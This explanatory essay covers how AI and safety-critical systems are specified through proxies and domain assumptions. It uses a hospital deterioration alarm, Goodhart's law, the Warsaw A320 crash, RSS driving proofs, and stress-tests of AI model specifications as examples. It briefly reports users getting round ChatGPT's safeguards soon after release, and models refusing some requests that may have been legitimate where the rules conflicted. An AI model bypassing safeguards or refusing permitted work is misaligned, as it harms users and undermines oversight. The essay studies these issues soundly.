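# Assumptions, Requirement Models and Proxy Measures in Specifying and Overseeing AI Systems

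## Why AI systems are specified and checked through stand-ins

People who build, audit or regulate an AI system want it to be safe or fair, or want to know that it is not yet dangerously capable. They can seldom observe these properties directly, so they use stand-ins that they can write down or count: a description of how the system should behave, a list of assumptions about where it will run, a test score, or the amount of computation used in training. Much of the work of specifying and overseeing AI consists of choosing these stand-ins and noticing when they stop working.

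One example is a hospital alarm for patients on an ordinary ward, who sometimes get worse quickly. Software reads the vital signs and laboratory results in the electronic record, estimates how much danger each patient is in, and pages a nurse when the estimate is high. The hospital wants deteriorating patients to be seen in time. That is the *target*, meaning what someone actually cares about.

### Why the target is out of reach

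Part of the target is in the future. The hospital wants to prevent a collapse, so the alarm has to sound or stay silent before one has happened.

Waiting to see what happens to a patient is of limited help in checking whether the patient was deteriorating. *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* defines deterioration as an acute worsening that substantially raises a patient's "short-term risk of death or serious harm", and reports that it affects up to 5% of hospitalized patients. That risk cannot be observed directly, and a patient who survives may still have been in grave danger all night. "In time" is even harder to check, because it means that an earlier visit would have changed the outcome, and no one can observe the same patient both with and without that visit. A property that people reason about but cannot observe directly is called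 a *construct*. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness and a defendant's risk of reoffending as examples.

Sometimes a good measurement exists but costs too much. The hospital could ask a panel of intensive-care specialists to read every chart and vote on who was deteriorating, but not for hundreds of thousands of admissions. *Setting and Measuring Goals*, a textbook chapter on software products that contain machine learning, illustrates this with hiring. College grades are cheap to collect, while a long trial period is far more accurate but far more expensive. How much it makes sense to spend depends on what a better decision is worth.

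People may also have different views of what the target is. A nurse, a relative and a hospital manager could disagree about whether a dying patient who has chosen comfort care counts as deteriorating for the alarm's purposes, or whether half an hour is "in time", and more data would not settle the matter. Fairness is the best-known case in AI. Jacobs and Wallach call it "essentially contested", meaning that it has several theoretical understandings, some of which conflict. They argue that many disputes over fairness formulas are really about values, and that the mathematics makes it harder for the people affected to take part.

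### From target to proxy

The next few terms come from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is for. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, define a *requirement* as a desired relationship among things in the world around the machine. For the alarm, the requirement might be that a nurse reaches every deteriorating patient within 30 minutes of onset, with no mention of software.

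A *specification* describes how the machine must behave at its boundary with the world, where someone can check it. For example, it might require the software to page the assigned nurse within one minute when the risk score passes a set level. It cannot include the patient's true condition, because the software has no access to it, or the nurse's walk to the bedside, because the software does not control it. Meeting the requirement therefore also depends on *domain assumptions*, which are statements about the world outside the machine. In this example, the assumptions are that staff enter vital signs promptly, pages arrive, and a nurse who gets one is free to go.

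With conventional software a programmer could now write the rule, but a learned model gets its rule from data. Developers give an algorithm the records of past patients, each marked with an outcome, and the algorithm fits a pattern. The outcome has to be in the records, and "was deteriorating" usually isn't. So the developers pick a *proxy*, an observable quantity used in place of a target or construct. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* describes a real alarm score of this type, built from 901,491 admissions at seven hospitals. The score predicts transfer to intensive care or death within the next 24 hours, two events that hospitals record and that often follow deterioration. The assumptions that link a proxy to its construct make up a *measurement model*, whether or not anyone has stated them.

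Something is taken for granted at every link:

| Link | In the alarm | What people assume |
|---|---|---|
| Target to requirement | "Seen in time" becomes "a nurse at the bedside within 30 minutes of onset" | Thirty minutes is soon enough, and a nurse's visit leads to the help the patient needs |
| Requirement to specification | The visit becomes a page within one minute of a high risk score | Staff chart promptly, the score rises when the patient worsens, the page arrives, the nurse is free |
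| Specification to proxy | "Risk" becomes the predicted chance of intensive care or death within 24 hours | Doctors transfer the patients who are deteriorating, and few others |

The assumption in the last row is weaker than it looks. *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children* discusses an earlier children's model, pCART, that predicted any transfer from ward to intensive care. Such transfers also reflect clinicians' subjective judgment and how full or well staffed the intensive care unit was. pCART scored 0.84 on a common measure of ranking, which means that, given one child who went to intensive care and one who did not, it ranked the transferred child higher about 84 times in 100. This score measures how well pCART predicted transfers, and how much it shows about deterioration depends on the assumption.

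The middle row also has a weak point, because an alarm only helps identify a patient in trouble, and a better score will not fix a slow response from the ward. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* separates these two steps and reports that delays in care are common even though early treatment is associated with better outcomes.

### Explicit and implicit abstractions

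Every stand-in leaves something out. An *explicit abstraction* is a simplification that its makers declare, so that others can test it. An *implicit abstraction* is a simplification built into a dataset or metric without anyone having stated it.

"Intensive care or death within 24 hours" is explicit, so a doctor at another hospital can object that her unit turns patients away when it has no beds. If the same data reached her as a spreadsheet with a column headed "deteriorated", the resulting model would be identical, but she would see no reason to object. Jacobs and Wallach describe a real case of a similar substitution in American healthcare, where models for choosing patients for extra support treated the cost of care as a measure of the need for it. Patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access, so cost understated their need.

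In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) propose a way to make such choices visible for generative AI. They borrow a scheme from political science with four levels: the *background concept*, meaning everything people understand by a word; the *systematized concept*, an explicit definition tied to observable things; the measuring instruments; and the resulting measurements. To measure text that demeans social groups, for example, they choose the groups, list linguistic patterns such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, count the patterns in each output and add up the counts. A colleague who reads the list might notice that it leaves out common slurs. Without a written definition, Wallach and colleagues argue, many of these choices can be examined only through the classifier or the annotation guidelines, which people outside machine learning may find hard to engage with.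 *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) records the systematized concept in a structured "concept spec" and adds a worksheet of criteria for judging it.

An abstraction can be wrong even when it is stated explicitly, and stating it takes work. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, warns that any problem statement will be imperfect, that perfecting one may cost more than it saves, and that a new system changes the situation it was meant for. He still wants the assumptions recorded, because they can hold in one place and fail in another. His example is a password lock that meets its specification in both an office and a care home, but fails in the care home because residents who cannot remember their passwords share them.

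### What designers, auditors and regulators need

A designer needs a target to work toward. For the alarm, this means an outcome for every past admission and a number for judging which of two versions is better. The designer can tolerate some noise in the outcomes if it averages out.

An auditor needs a claim that could turn out false. *Setting and Measuring Goals* offers the rule of thumb of imagining a developer arguing before a judge that the product met its goal, perhaps after an independent party has rebuilt and rerun the measure. "The alarm is accurate" would fail this test, but a claim might pass if it gave a specific ranking score for a specific outcome, measured on all adult ward admissions at named hospitals between two dates.

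A regulator needs an enforceable threshold that is the same for every hospital and practical for an inspector to check, which favours crude measures. The number of minutes between a page and arrival at the bedside would probably make a better rule than a subtle index of timely care, even if doctors thought the index was more accurate.

If one number is used for all three purposes, the designer spends months improving the same figure that the auditor and the regulator rely on as evidence. Economists and social scientists encountered this problem decades before AI developers did.

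### Where the ideas come from

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation and began to steer by the quantity of money, which looked more manageable. Charles Goodhart, an economist who spent many years at the Bank of England, tells the story in *Goodhart’s law* (2018). Each country tended to choose the measure of money whose past relationship with national income seemed most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. (Some disappointment was likely anyway, since whatever looks steadiest in past data has probably been lucky.)

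At a conference in Sydney that July, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, traces the first reference to the law to his "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience". He meant the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on limited observation. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that writers have since used the term so broadly that its meaning may be ambiguous.

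*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains the original idea with the example of wedding rings. If ring sales predict births a year or so later, a government might restrict ring sales to slow population growth. The policy would fail because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. The correlation depended on customs that held while nobody interfered with it.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, made a related point about social statistics, arguably before Goodhart. He wrote that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making", the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. Goodhart's sentence is about a statistic that stops being informative, while Campbell's adds that the activity being measured can get worse. If a health ministry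 ranked hospitals by their unplanned transfers to intensive care, a hospital could relabel some transfers as planned, which would make the figure less accurate. It could also keep very sick patients on the ward, which would harm them. The ministry might overlook the manipulation, since Goodhart observes that authorities who set a target often want to show that it was met and may tolerate manipulation to do so.

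AI researchers took their remedies from requirements engineering and the social sciences. Zave recounts how she and Michael Jackson developed their account of requirements, specifications and domain knowledge in a series of papers from 1992 onward. Social scientists had spent more than fifty years measuring abstractions such as ideology and democracy. Jacobs and Wallach applied the social scientists' methods to algorithmic fairness, including tests of *construct validity*, the degree to which a measure supports the conclusions people draw from it.

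### Two ways a stand-in fails

Stand-ins can fail in two ways. If a domain assumption is false, the machine can meet its specification without producing the intended result. If a proxy diverges from its target, the measured value can look good even when the target is in poor shape.

Both can happen at once. Suppose 50 patients deteriorate in 1,000 admissions (all the figures in this example except the 5% rate are invented). Doctors send 40 patients to intensive care, including 30 of the 50 and 10 others whom they want to watch closely. The other 20 deteriorating patients stay on the ward because the unit is full or because nobody noticed. An alarm that predicts transfers perfectly would fire for exactly the 40 patients sent to intensive care and get a perfect test score. But it would catch only 30 of the 50 deteriorating patients, or 60%, and one in four alarms would be for someone who was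 not deteriorating. If the ward is also short of staff and nurses reach only 24 of those 30 within half an hour, the requirement is met for 24 of the 50 patients, or 48%.

The staffing problem is fairly easy to find because the hospital can compare when each page was sent with when the nurse visited. The 20 missed patients are harder to find because, according to the proxy, the alarm missed no one. Using the alarm can make this problem worse. When an alarm brings a nurse early and treatment on the ward succeeds, the patient never needs intensive care, so the record shows a false alarm. Retraining the model on those records teaches it not to raise alarms for the patients it helped most.

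To find the missing 20, someone has to use the expensive measurement again, this time on a sample. If specialists read 100 charts chosen at random from the 960 patients who set off no alarm, they should find about two patients who were deteriorating.

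## Writing down the requirement and the assumptions it depends on

Getting from a specification to a requirement takes an argument. Zave and Michael Jackson, in a framework that reached its mature form in 1997, put that argument in one line:

D, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ stands for entailment. Anyone who accepts the domain assumptions D and the specification S can deduce the requirement R without any other knowledge of the world. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) writes E instead of D and treats needing no other knowledge as the essence of the relation. If a designer has to add "and of course the nurses carry their pagers" to deduce R, then D was incomplete.

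Jackson's example is a lift. Under the specification, the software must switch off the motor when the sensor at the requested floor comes on. The passengers' requirement is that the car stops level with the floor. Two facts about the equipment connect the specification to the requirement: the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. The car therefore stops a quarter of an inch low, which is good enough. If wear lets it coast for 10 inches, it will stop 1.75 inches too high and someone may trip, even though the software follows the specification exactly. The specification doesn't refer to the car's position, so it cannot guarantee the requirement on its own.

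Writing D down can also show that no software can meet the requirement. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot distinguish between passengers, so the customer needs different equipment. He adds that D should describe the world as it will be once the machine is running. For example, nurses may check on every patient each hour before the hospital installs its alarm, but wait to be paged once it is in place.

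### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. Two of the 70 people on board died. The official accident report (transcribed by the University of Bielefeld, 1996) describes the logic that governed the aircraft's braking.

An airliner like this one should not deploy its thrust reversers, which turn engine thrust forwards, or its ground spoilers, which destroy the wings' lift, while it is flying. Software has no direct access to "flying", so the A320 relied on sensors. The spoilers would extend if both main landing-gear legs carried enough weight to compress their shock absorbers (at least 6,300 kg each), or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers needed weight on both legs. (The textbook chapter *Gathering Requirements*, which uses the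 crash to illustrate false assumptions, applies the either-or test to the reversers as well. The official report does not.)

Other aircraft had reported windshear, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked to the right against a crosswind, although much of the wind had by then become a tailwind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left touched down nine seconds later, 755 metres further on. Until then the spoilers and thrust reversers stayed locked, and the crew could not override the lock. The wheel brakes, which had their own wheel-speed condition, took about four seconds more. The aircraft left the wet runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment.

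The software behaved as specified, but its designers had made two assumptions about how the sensors matched the world. The first was that an aircraft with weight on both legs is on the ground. Protection against deploying the reversers in flight depends on this assumption, which held at Warsaw. The second was that an aircraft on the ground has weight on both legs, or at least both sets of wheels spinning. Stopping in time depends on this assumption, which was false for the nine seconds that the aircraft rolled on one leg.

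In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin recommends a habit that helps expose such gaps. The analyst lists every variable in the system's description and, for each one that represents something outside the machine, adds a second variable with "sensed" in front of its name. Once "touchdown" and "sensed touchdown" are separate entries, someone has to ask when they might differ.

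The investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions and treated the braking design as a further factor. The pilots had landed with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit, although they could still have abandoned the landing and tried again. So D also contained an assumption about pilots, which failed in the same storm as the assumption about landing gear.

### Why independence belongs on the list

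Shared causes like that storm complicate the arithmetic of a requirement. Suppose the hospital wants nurses to see at least 60% of deteriorating patients in time (all the figures here are invented). Staff take readings on time for 90% of these patients. The specification says that the model must catch 80% of them when it has timely readings, and it does. Nurses respond in time to 85% of alarms. A patient benefits only if all three steps work. If the failures are independent, meaning that a failure at one step makes a failure at another no more or less likely, the shares multiply:

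0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.612

About 61% of patients are seen in time, although the model meets its 80% specification.

Without independence, the three rates allow a wide range of results. If each rate held across 1,000 deteriorating patients, readings would be late for 100, the model would miss 200, and nurses would be late for 150. The hospital would see 550 patients in time if no patient suffered two failures, and 800 if the failures overlapped as much as possible. The true figure could therefore be anything from 55% to 80%. The three rates are enough to support a requirement of 55%, but not one of 60%, unless D also states how the failures combine. Independence is one such assumption about the ward, and the hospital has to declare it and check it like the others.

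The independence assumption could easily be false. Suppose half the patients deteriorate at night, when there are fewer staff to chart readings and respond to alarms. Readings are on time for 98% of patients by day and 82% by night, and nurses respond on time for 95% and 75%. The averages are still 90% and 85%, and the overall result barely changes, at 62%. But the hospital now sees 74% of patients who deteriorate by day in time, and only 49% of those who deteriorate at night. Dependence can also lower the overall result. In a flu outbreak, the model might catch nearly every deteriorating patient, but the alarms might then come faster than nurses can answer them.

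The hospital can avoid the assumption by measuring each rate only among patients who got through the previous step. It would measure what share of patients with timely readings the model caught, and then what share of those patients a nurse reached. These rates are conditional probabilities, so they multiply exactly however the failures are related. A hospital still choosing an alarm probably won't have them. Its 80% may come from a vendor's test on complete records from elsewhere, and its 85% from a log of all alarms, including false ones. Multiplying those figures assumes that they also hold for the patients who reach each step.

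### Looking for what would defeat each goal

Whoever thought of those three steps could have missed a fourth. KAOS, a method for modelling goals, makes the search for such steps more systematic. Its treatment of failure goes back to van Lamsweerde and Letier's *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*.

The analyst starts with the overall goal and splits it into sub-goals until a single person, device or program can be responsible for each. Sub-goals for the software go into S, and sub-goals for anyone or anything else are expectations, which go into D. Van Lamsweerde's *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems* gives three tests of a good split. The sub-goals, together with known facts about the domain, must guarantee the parent goal, they must not contradict one another, and none may be superfluous.

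Then the analyst looks for ways each sub-goal could fail. An *obstacle* is a condition that can occur and would defeat the goal. A good way to find obstacles is to list what must be true for the goal to succeed and negate each condition. To reach the bedside within 30 minutes of a page, a nurse must receive the page, be free to go, and find the patient there. The obstacles include a dead spot in the pager network, an emergency two rooms away, and a patient who has gone for a scan. The analyst estimates how likely each obstacle is and how much harm it would do, then changes the design to deal with the worst. For instance, a page that nobody acknowledges within five minutes could go to a second nurse. That fix adds a new sub-goal with its own obstacles, so the process repeats until the remaining obstacles are rare or tolerable.

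*Assessing requirements-related risks through probabilistic goals and obstacles* (Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, 2013) adds probabilities to an ambulance example. A standard requires an ambulance to reach the scene within 14 minutes in 95% of cases. In the paper's model, dispatchers allocate an ambulance in time in 98% of cases, the crew sets off in time in 98.9% of those, and the ambulance then arrives in time in 95.7% of those. (The paper prints 98.4% for the middle step, but its inputs and final answer both imply 98.9%.) Each step succeeds more than 95% of the time, but all three succeed in only 92.8% of cases, so the design doesn't meet the standard. In the last step, the ambulance can get lost, get stuck in traffic or break down. Removing any one of these obstacles still leaves the total under 95%, but removing any two is enough to meet the standard.

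Each rate covers only the cases that reach that step, so multiplying the rates along the chain is fairly safe. Multiplying is riskier for backups, because they may fail together. Dispatchers can alert a crew at its station by fax, which works 90% of the time, or by phone, which works 95% of the time. If the two fail independently, 99.5% of alerts get through. If a single power cut tends to disable both, that figure could drop to 95%, and the success rate for the whole ambulance chain to about 90%.

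What the search turns up goes into a register of assumptions. Each entry has an owner, who must act if the assumption fails, the evidence for it so far, and a check that would reveal a failure. For the alarm it might look like this:

| Assumption | Owner | Evidence | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings are on time for 90% of deteriorating patients | Head of nursing | Three months of chart timestamps | Monthly report, split by shift |
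| The model catches 80% of deteriorating patients who have timely readings | Data team | Specialists' review of 200 local cases | New sample every quarter and after each update |
| Nurses respond in time to 85% of alarms | Ward manager | Logs of pages and visits | Weekly log, split by shift |
| Failures at the three steps are independent | Patient-safety lead | None | Follow the same patients through all three steps |
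| Nurses keep up their own rounds once the alarm is running | Ward manager | Interviews before installation | Count unprompted visits before and after |

No evidence supports the fourth assumption, and the hospital should know this before it quotes 61% to anyone. The register can later be used in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, but it includes only the assumptions somebody thought of. In *Handling Knowledge Uncertainty in Risk-Based Requirements Engineering*, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde count the completeness of the assumptions among the things engineers are uncertain about.

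### When the specification comes from data

A tester can check the lift software by switching a sensor on and seeing whether the motor command changes. The claim "catches 80% of deteriorating patients" is different because it concerns both the model and a population of patients. Berry argues in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* that the specification of a learned system includes the data it learned from. D must then include the claim that those data are true and representative, and whether the system satisfies S becomes an empirical question.

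One consequence is sampling error. If specialists identify 200 deteriorating patients and the model caught 160 of them, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 85%. With the other two rates fixed and independence assumed, the share of patients seen in time is between 57% and 65%, so the hospital can no longer be confident of reaching 60%.

The rate can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose three quarters of the deteriorating patients have infections, of which the model catches 90%, and the rest have heart problems, of which it catches 50%. The model then catches 80% overall. On a ward with equal numbers of each, the same model catches 70%, and the three steps together achieve 54%. Designers can limit this problem by declaring an operational design domain, the conditions in which they intend the system to work.

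The required rate also depends on D. Berry imagines 1,000 images, 200 of which contain a stop sign. A classifier picks out 400 images, including 190 of the 200, so it finds 95% of the signs, but more than half of its picks are wrong. That is acceptable if people will remove the errors before using the images as training data. In a self-driving car, nobody has time to remove them, and the car would brake for signs that aren't there, with other drivers close behind.

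Assumptions about people can get into the training data as well. *Gathering Requirements* describes a smartwatch that detects falls and lets the wearer cancel the call for help. A wearer embarrassed about a real fall may cancel the call, and developers who treat every cancellation as a false alarm will train the next model to ignore such falls. The chapter suggests separate buttons for "I did not fall" and "I do not need help right now".

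### Specifications in prose

Developers of general-purpose chatbots can't reduce good behaviour to a single rate, so some describe it in ordinary prose. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how an assistant should behave, and developers use such documents in training. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment method, a model learns to reason through written safety rules before it answers.

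These specifications rely on assumptions about the world. The Model Spec, for example, tells the assistant to "assume best intentions". The assistant cannot see a user's intentions, so how well the rule works depends on who is asking.

Principles in a long list can also conflict. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde call two goals potentially conflicting if they cannot both be satisfied in some circumstance that can really arise. Two principles may coexist in a document until a user's request creates such a circumstance. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) set out to generate many such requests in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*.

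The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "task adherence" and "business optimization". Three language models then wrote user requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict, along with versions that favoured one of the values. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will "definitely" halve IT costs, with no caveats. After filtering, more than 410,000 scenarios remained.

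Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and the researchers used an automated classifier to place every answer on the scale. They measured disagreement by calculating the standard deviation of the models' scores for each of the two values and taking the larger. In a varied subset of 300,000 scenarios, at least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

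Companies train their models on different documents, so disagreement between companies' models need not mean that any document is faulty. Zhang and colleagues therefore separately compared the answers of five OpenAI models with the April 2025 Model Spec, then the only detailed public specification. Three models from different companies judged the answers, and an answer failed if most of them rated it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five models failed in 1.1% of randomly sampled scenarios and in 5.1% of scenarios where they strongly disagreed with one another. When the researchers sorted scenarios by disagreement, this rate rose from 0.7% at the low end to 9.7% at the high end.

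The reasoning is that if five very different answers all break the rules, perhaps every possible answer would. In some of these scenarios, the user asked for information that had legitimate research uses but could also cause harm. Answering broke a safety principle, and refusing broke the principle "assume best intentions". If a specification contradicts itself in some situation, it is useless as a premise there, because anything follows from a contradiction.

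Some passages were too loose to separate good answers from poor ones. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all five models refused. Some also gave safety advice and others only refused, but the judges passed them all.

The judges often disagreed. Pairs agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.42. In one case, a user wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 passed the resulting answer because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two established theories made it inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues treat such disagreements as signs of wording that needs work, which seems right, but the disagreements also make the failure rates uncertain. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, the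 9.7% rate rises to 49.4%.

So the study is better at finding weak passages than at measuring how often they matter. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, and at least one of the five OpenAI models still passed in about 95% of the cases where they disagreed strongly. The models may also share a fault that the Model Spec did not cause. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues see a tension in the Model Spec between factual accuracy and presenting any point of view, but the models may have misapplied a rule that was clear enough.

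### The objection to drawing a boundary at all

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, a 2019 paper by Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and their co-authors, is the best-known criticism of this way of working, and better drafting would not answer it. Computer scientists value abstraction because it lets them ignore detail. The paper argues that this detail is often the social setting, and that fairness is a property of that setting more than of the software inside it.

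"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes five traps that could each catch the alarm's designers. In the framing trap, they model only part of the system that matters, for instance by studying the risk score and leaving out the nurses. In the portability trap, they move a system to a place it doesn't suit, such as a small hospital with no intensive care unit. In the formalism trap, they replace a contested idea with a formula, as when "within 30 minutes" replaces "in time". In the ripple effect trap, they fail to foresee how the technology will change the people around it. For example, managers might cut night staff because the alarm monitors patients. In the solutionism trap, they overlook the possibility that the best remedy isn't technology.

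A defender of D, S ⊢ R can reply that a written model at least shows what its makers left out. This reply works well against the framing and portability traps. The hospital could not get from the model's 80% to its own requirement without including the nurses, and a buyer elsewhere can object to any entries in the register that are false on her ward. The reply is weaker against ripple effects. Jackson asks for a description of the world after installation, but he admits that changes in human habits are very hard to predict. The reply is weaker still against formalism. Writing "30 minutes" gives people something definite to dispute, but it doesn't determine who gets a say, and a tidy table can make the matter look settled.

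It helps with solutionism when the analysis starts from a goal that leaves the choice of solution open. If the top goal is "the alarm catches deteriorating patients", the hospital has already decided to buy software. If it is "nurses see deteriorating patients in time", the hospital can compare software with alternatives such as hiring. In the example with day and night shifts, bringing night-time charting and response up to the daytime level would raise the share of deteriorating patients seen in time from 62% to 74%. To get the same result with the existing staff, the model would have to catch 96% of deteriorating patients instead of 80%.

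## Stating the conditions under which a guarantee holds

The assumption "other drivers brake sensibly" can go in a register of assumptions, but it is too vague to calculate from. "The car in front never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared" may be false, but it lets a designer work out what the car behind must do while that limit holds. The designer can then claim that a property holds as long as the world stays within the stated limits. Engineers call this an *assume-guarantee contract*. It pairs an assumption A about the surroundings with a guarantee G about the system, and a system satisfies the contract if G is true whenever A is.

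Self-driving cars make a good case to study because their designers have no control over the other people on the road.

### Where the car drives and what others do

The operational design domain sets the broadest limits. For a robot taxi, these might be mapped streets in one city, speeds up to 80 km/h, and no snow or heavy rain. The car has to detect when it has left the domain, so "no heavy rain" must be defined as a reading on a rain sensor. That reading may not match the actual rain, just as the sensed touchdown at Warsaw did not match the actual touchdown. Designers must also decide what the car does at the boundary, such as slowing down and pulling over.

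Even on a dry street well inside the domain, the driver ahead can brake hard. IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, defines a minimum set of assumptions about such "reasonably foreseeable behaviors of other road users" for a set of driving scenarios, according to IEEE's working group. Developers must consider these assumptions when they build a safety-related model, which is the part of a driving system that represents what is dangerous. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, covers how to choose numerical values for the assumptions in a given scenario, update them as the scenario unfolds, and validate them by analysing the model's output (IEEE, 2024). The working group warns that compliance with the companion document does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

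People can disagree about what is "reasonably foreseeable". Most cars can brake harder than their drivers usually do, so a designer has to choose between planning for typical braking and planning for the hardest braking the car is capable of.

### A following distance with a proof

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They wanted a proof of safety because they thought test driving could never supply enough evidence. They estimated that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and they aimed for one per billion. At 30 miles an hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would restart the count.

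RSS is meant to ensure that a car never *causes* a crash, under one interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car with others on every side cannot stop one of them from steering into it. RSS formalises five common-sense rules, the first of which is not to hit anyone from behind.

Take two cars in one lane, both moving forwards. The smallest safe gap between them, d, is

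d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The symbols are:

- v and u, the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ (the Greek letter rho), the rear car's response time
- a, the most the rear car may accelerate during that time
- b, the least braking the rear car applies afterwards
- B, the hardest braking the rear car expects from the front car

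The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² during the response, braking of 4 m/s² behind and at most 8 m/s² in front. Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375

The rear car needs about 65.4 m to stop and the front car needs 25 m, so a gap of about 40.4 m, or about two seconds of travel, is safe.

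RSS also defines how the rear car must respond when the gap falls below d. For the first ρ seconds, it may do anything except accelerate at more than a. It must then brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must not start moving again while the gap is unsafe.

The proof that the rear car never hits the front car is by induction over the episodes in which the gap is unsafe. The gap must become unsafe before any collision. At that moment, the gap equals d, which is defined to be long enough for the rear car's response to prevent a collision if the front car brakes no harder than B. The episode therefore ends without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next one.

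When several cars are nearby, a self-driving car calculates an acceleration limit for each one and obeys the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this depends on their choice of rules. If the rules also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, it could face contradictory demands.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that handles both discrete decisions and continuous motion, to prove the rules for driving along a lane. The project also compiled the verified model into code, with monitors that measure how well a simulation agrees with the model.

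Now suppose the front car can brake at 10 m/s². It stops in 20 m instead of 25 m, so the safe gap is about 45.4 m. A rear car following at 40.4 m could hit the stationary car at about 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h. The proof is still correct, because the theorem covers only front cars that brake at 8 m/s² or less. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge, the rear car cannot determine how hard the front car can brake.

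Spare margin elsewhere may hide the error for a long time. If the rear car holds its speed during the half-second instead of accelerating, it needs a gap of exactly 40 m and stops about 40 cm short of the other car. A fleet operator who looked only at collisions would miss the error, but could find it by logging how hard the cars ahead brake and checking for readings above 8 m/s².

RSS covers driving decisions and also assumes that the hardware and software work. For sensing errors, the Mobileye paper relies on redundant sensors failing independently, the same kind of assumption that caused trouble on the hospital ward.

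### What caution costs

One remedy is to assume the worst, but this makes the car less useful. The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were. Its last column shows how many cars per hour could pass a point in one lane if every car were 5 m long and kept exactly the safe gap.

| Assumption | Safe gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
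| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 1,430 |
| Response takes 1 s | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| Rear car manages only 3 m/s², for example on a wet road | 58.8 m | 1,130 |
| Front car could stop instantly | 65.4 m | 1,020 |

In the last row, the rear car treats every car ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption. Long gaps also encourage other drivers to cut in, and each one makes the gap unsafe again.

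Raising the assumed maximum braking from 8 to 10 m/s² reduces the lane's capacity by a tenth and protects against cars with better brakes. Engineering cannot determine whether that tradeoff is worthwhile. The Mobileye paper proposes that regulators set the values, since they determine what drivers may assume about one another. It allows different values for robots and people, and for wet or icy roads.

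### Guaranteed Safe AI

The following-distance proof covers one behaviour of one kind of machine. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for guarantees of this sort for AI in general. It argues that testing can find particular failures but does not establish a limit on the failures it misses. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

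The proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. The vocabulary differs slightly from Jackson's. A safety specification is usually about effects in the world, so it corresponds to his requirement R, and the world model corresponds to his domain assumptions D.

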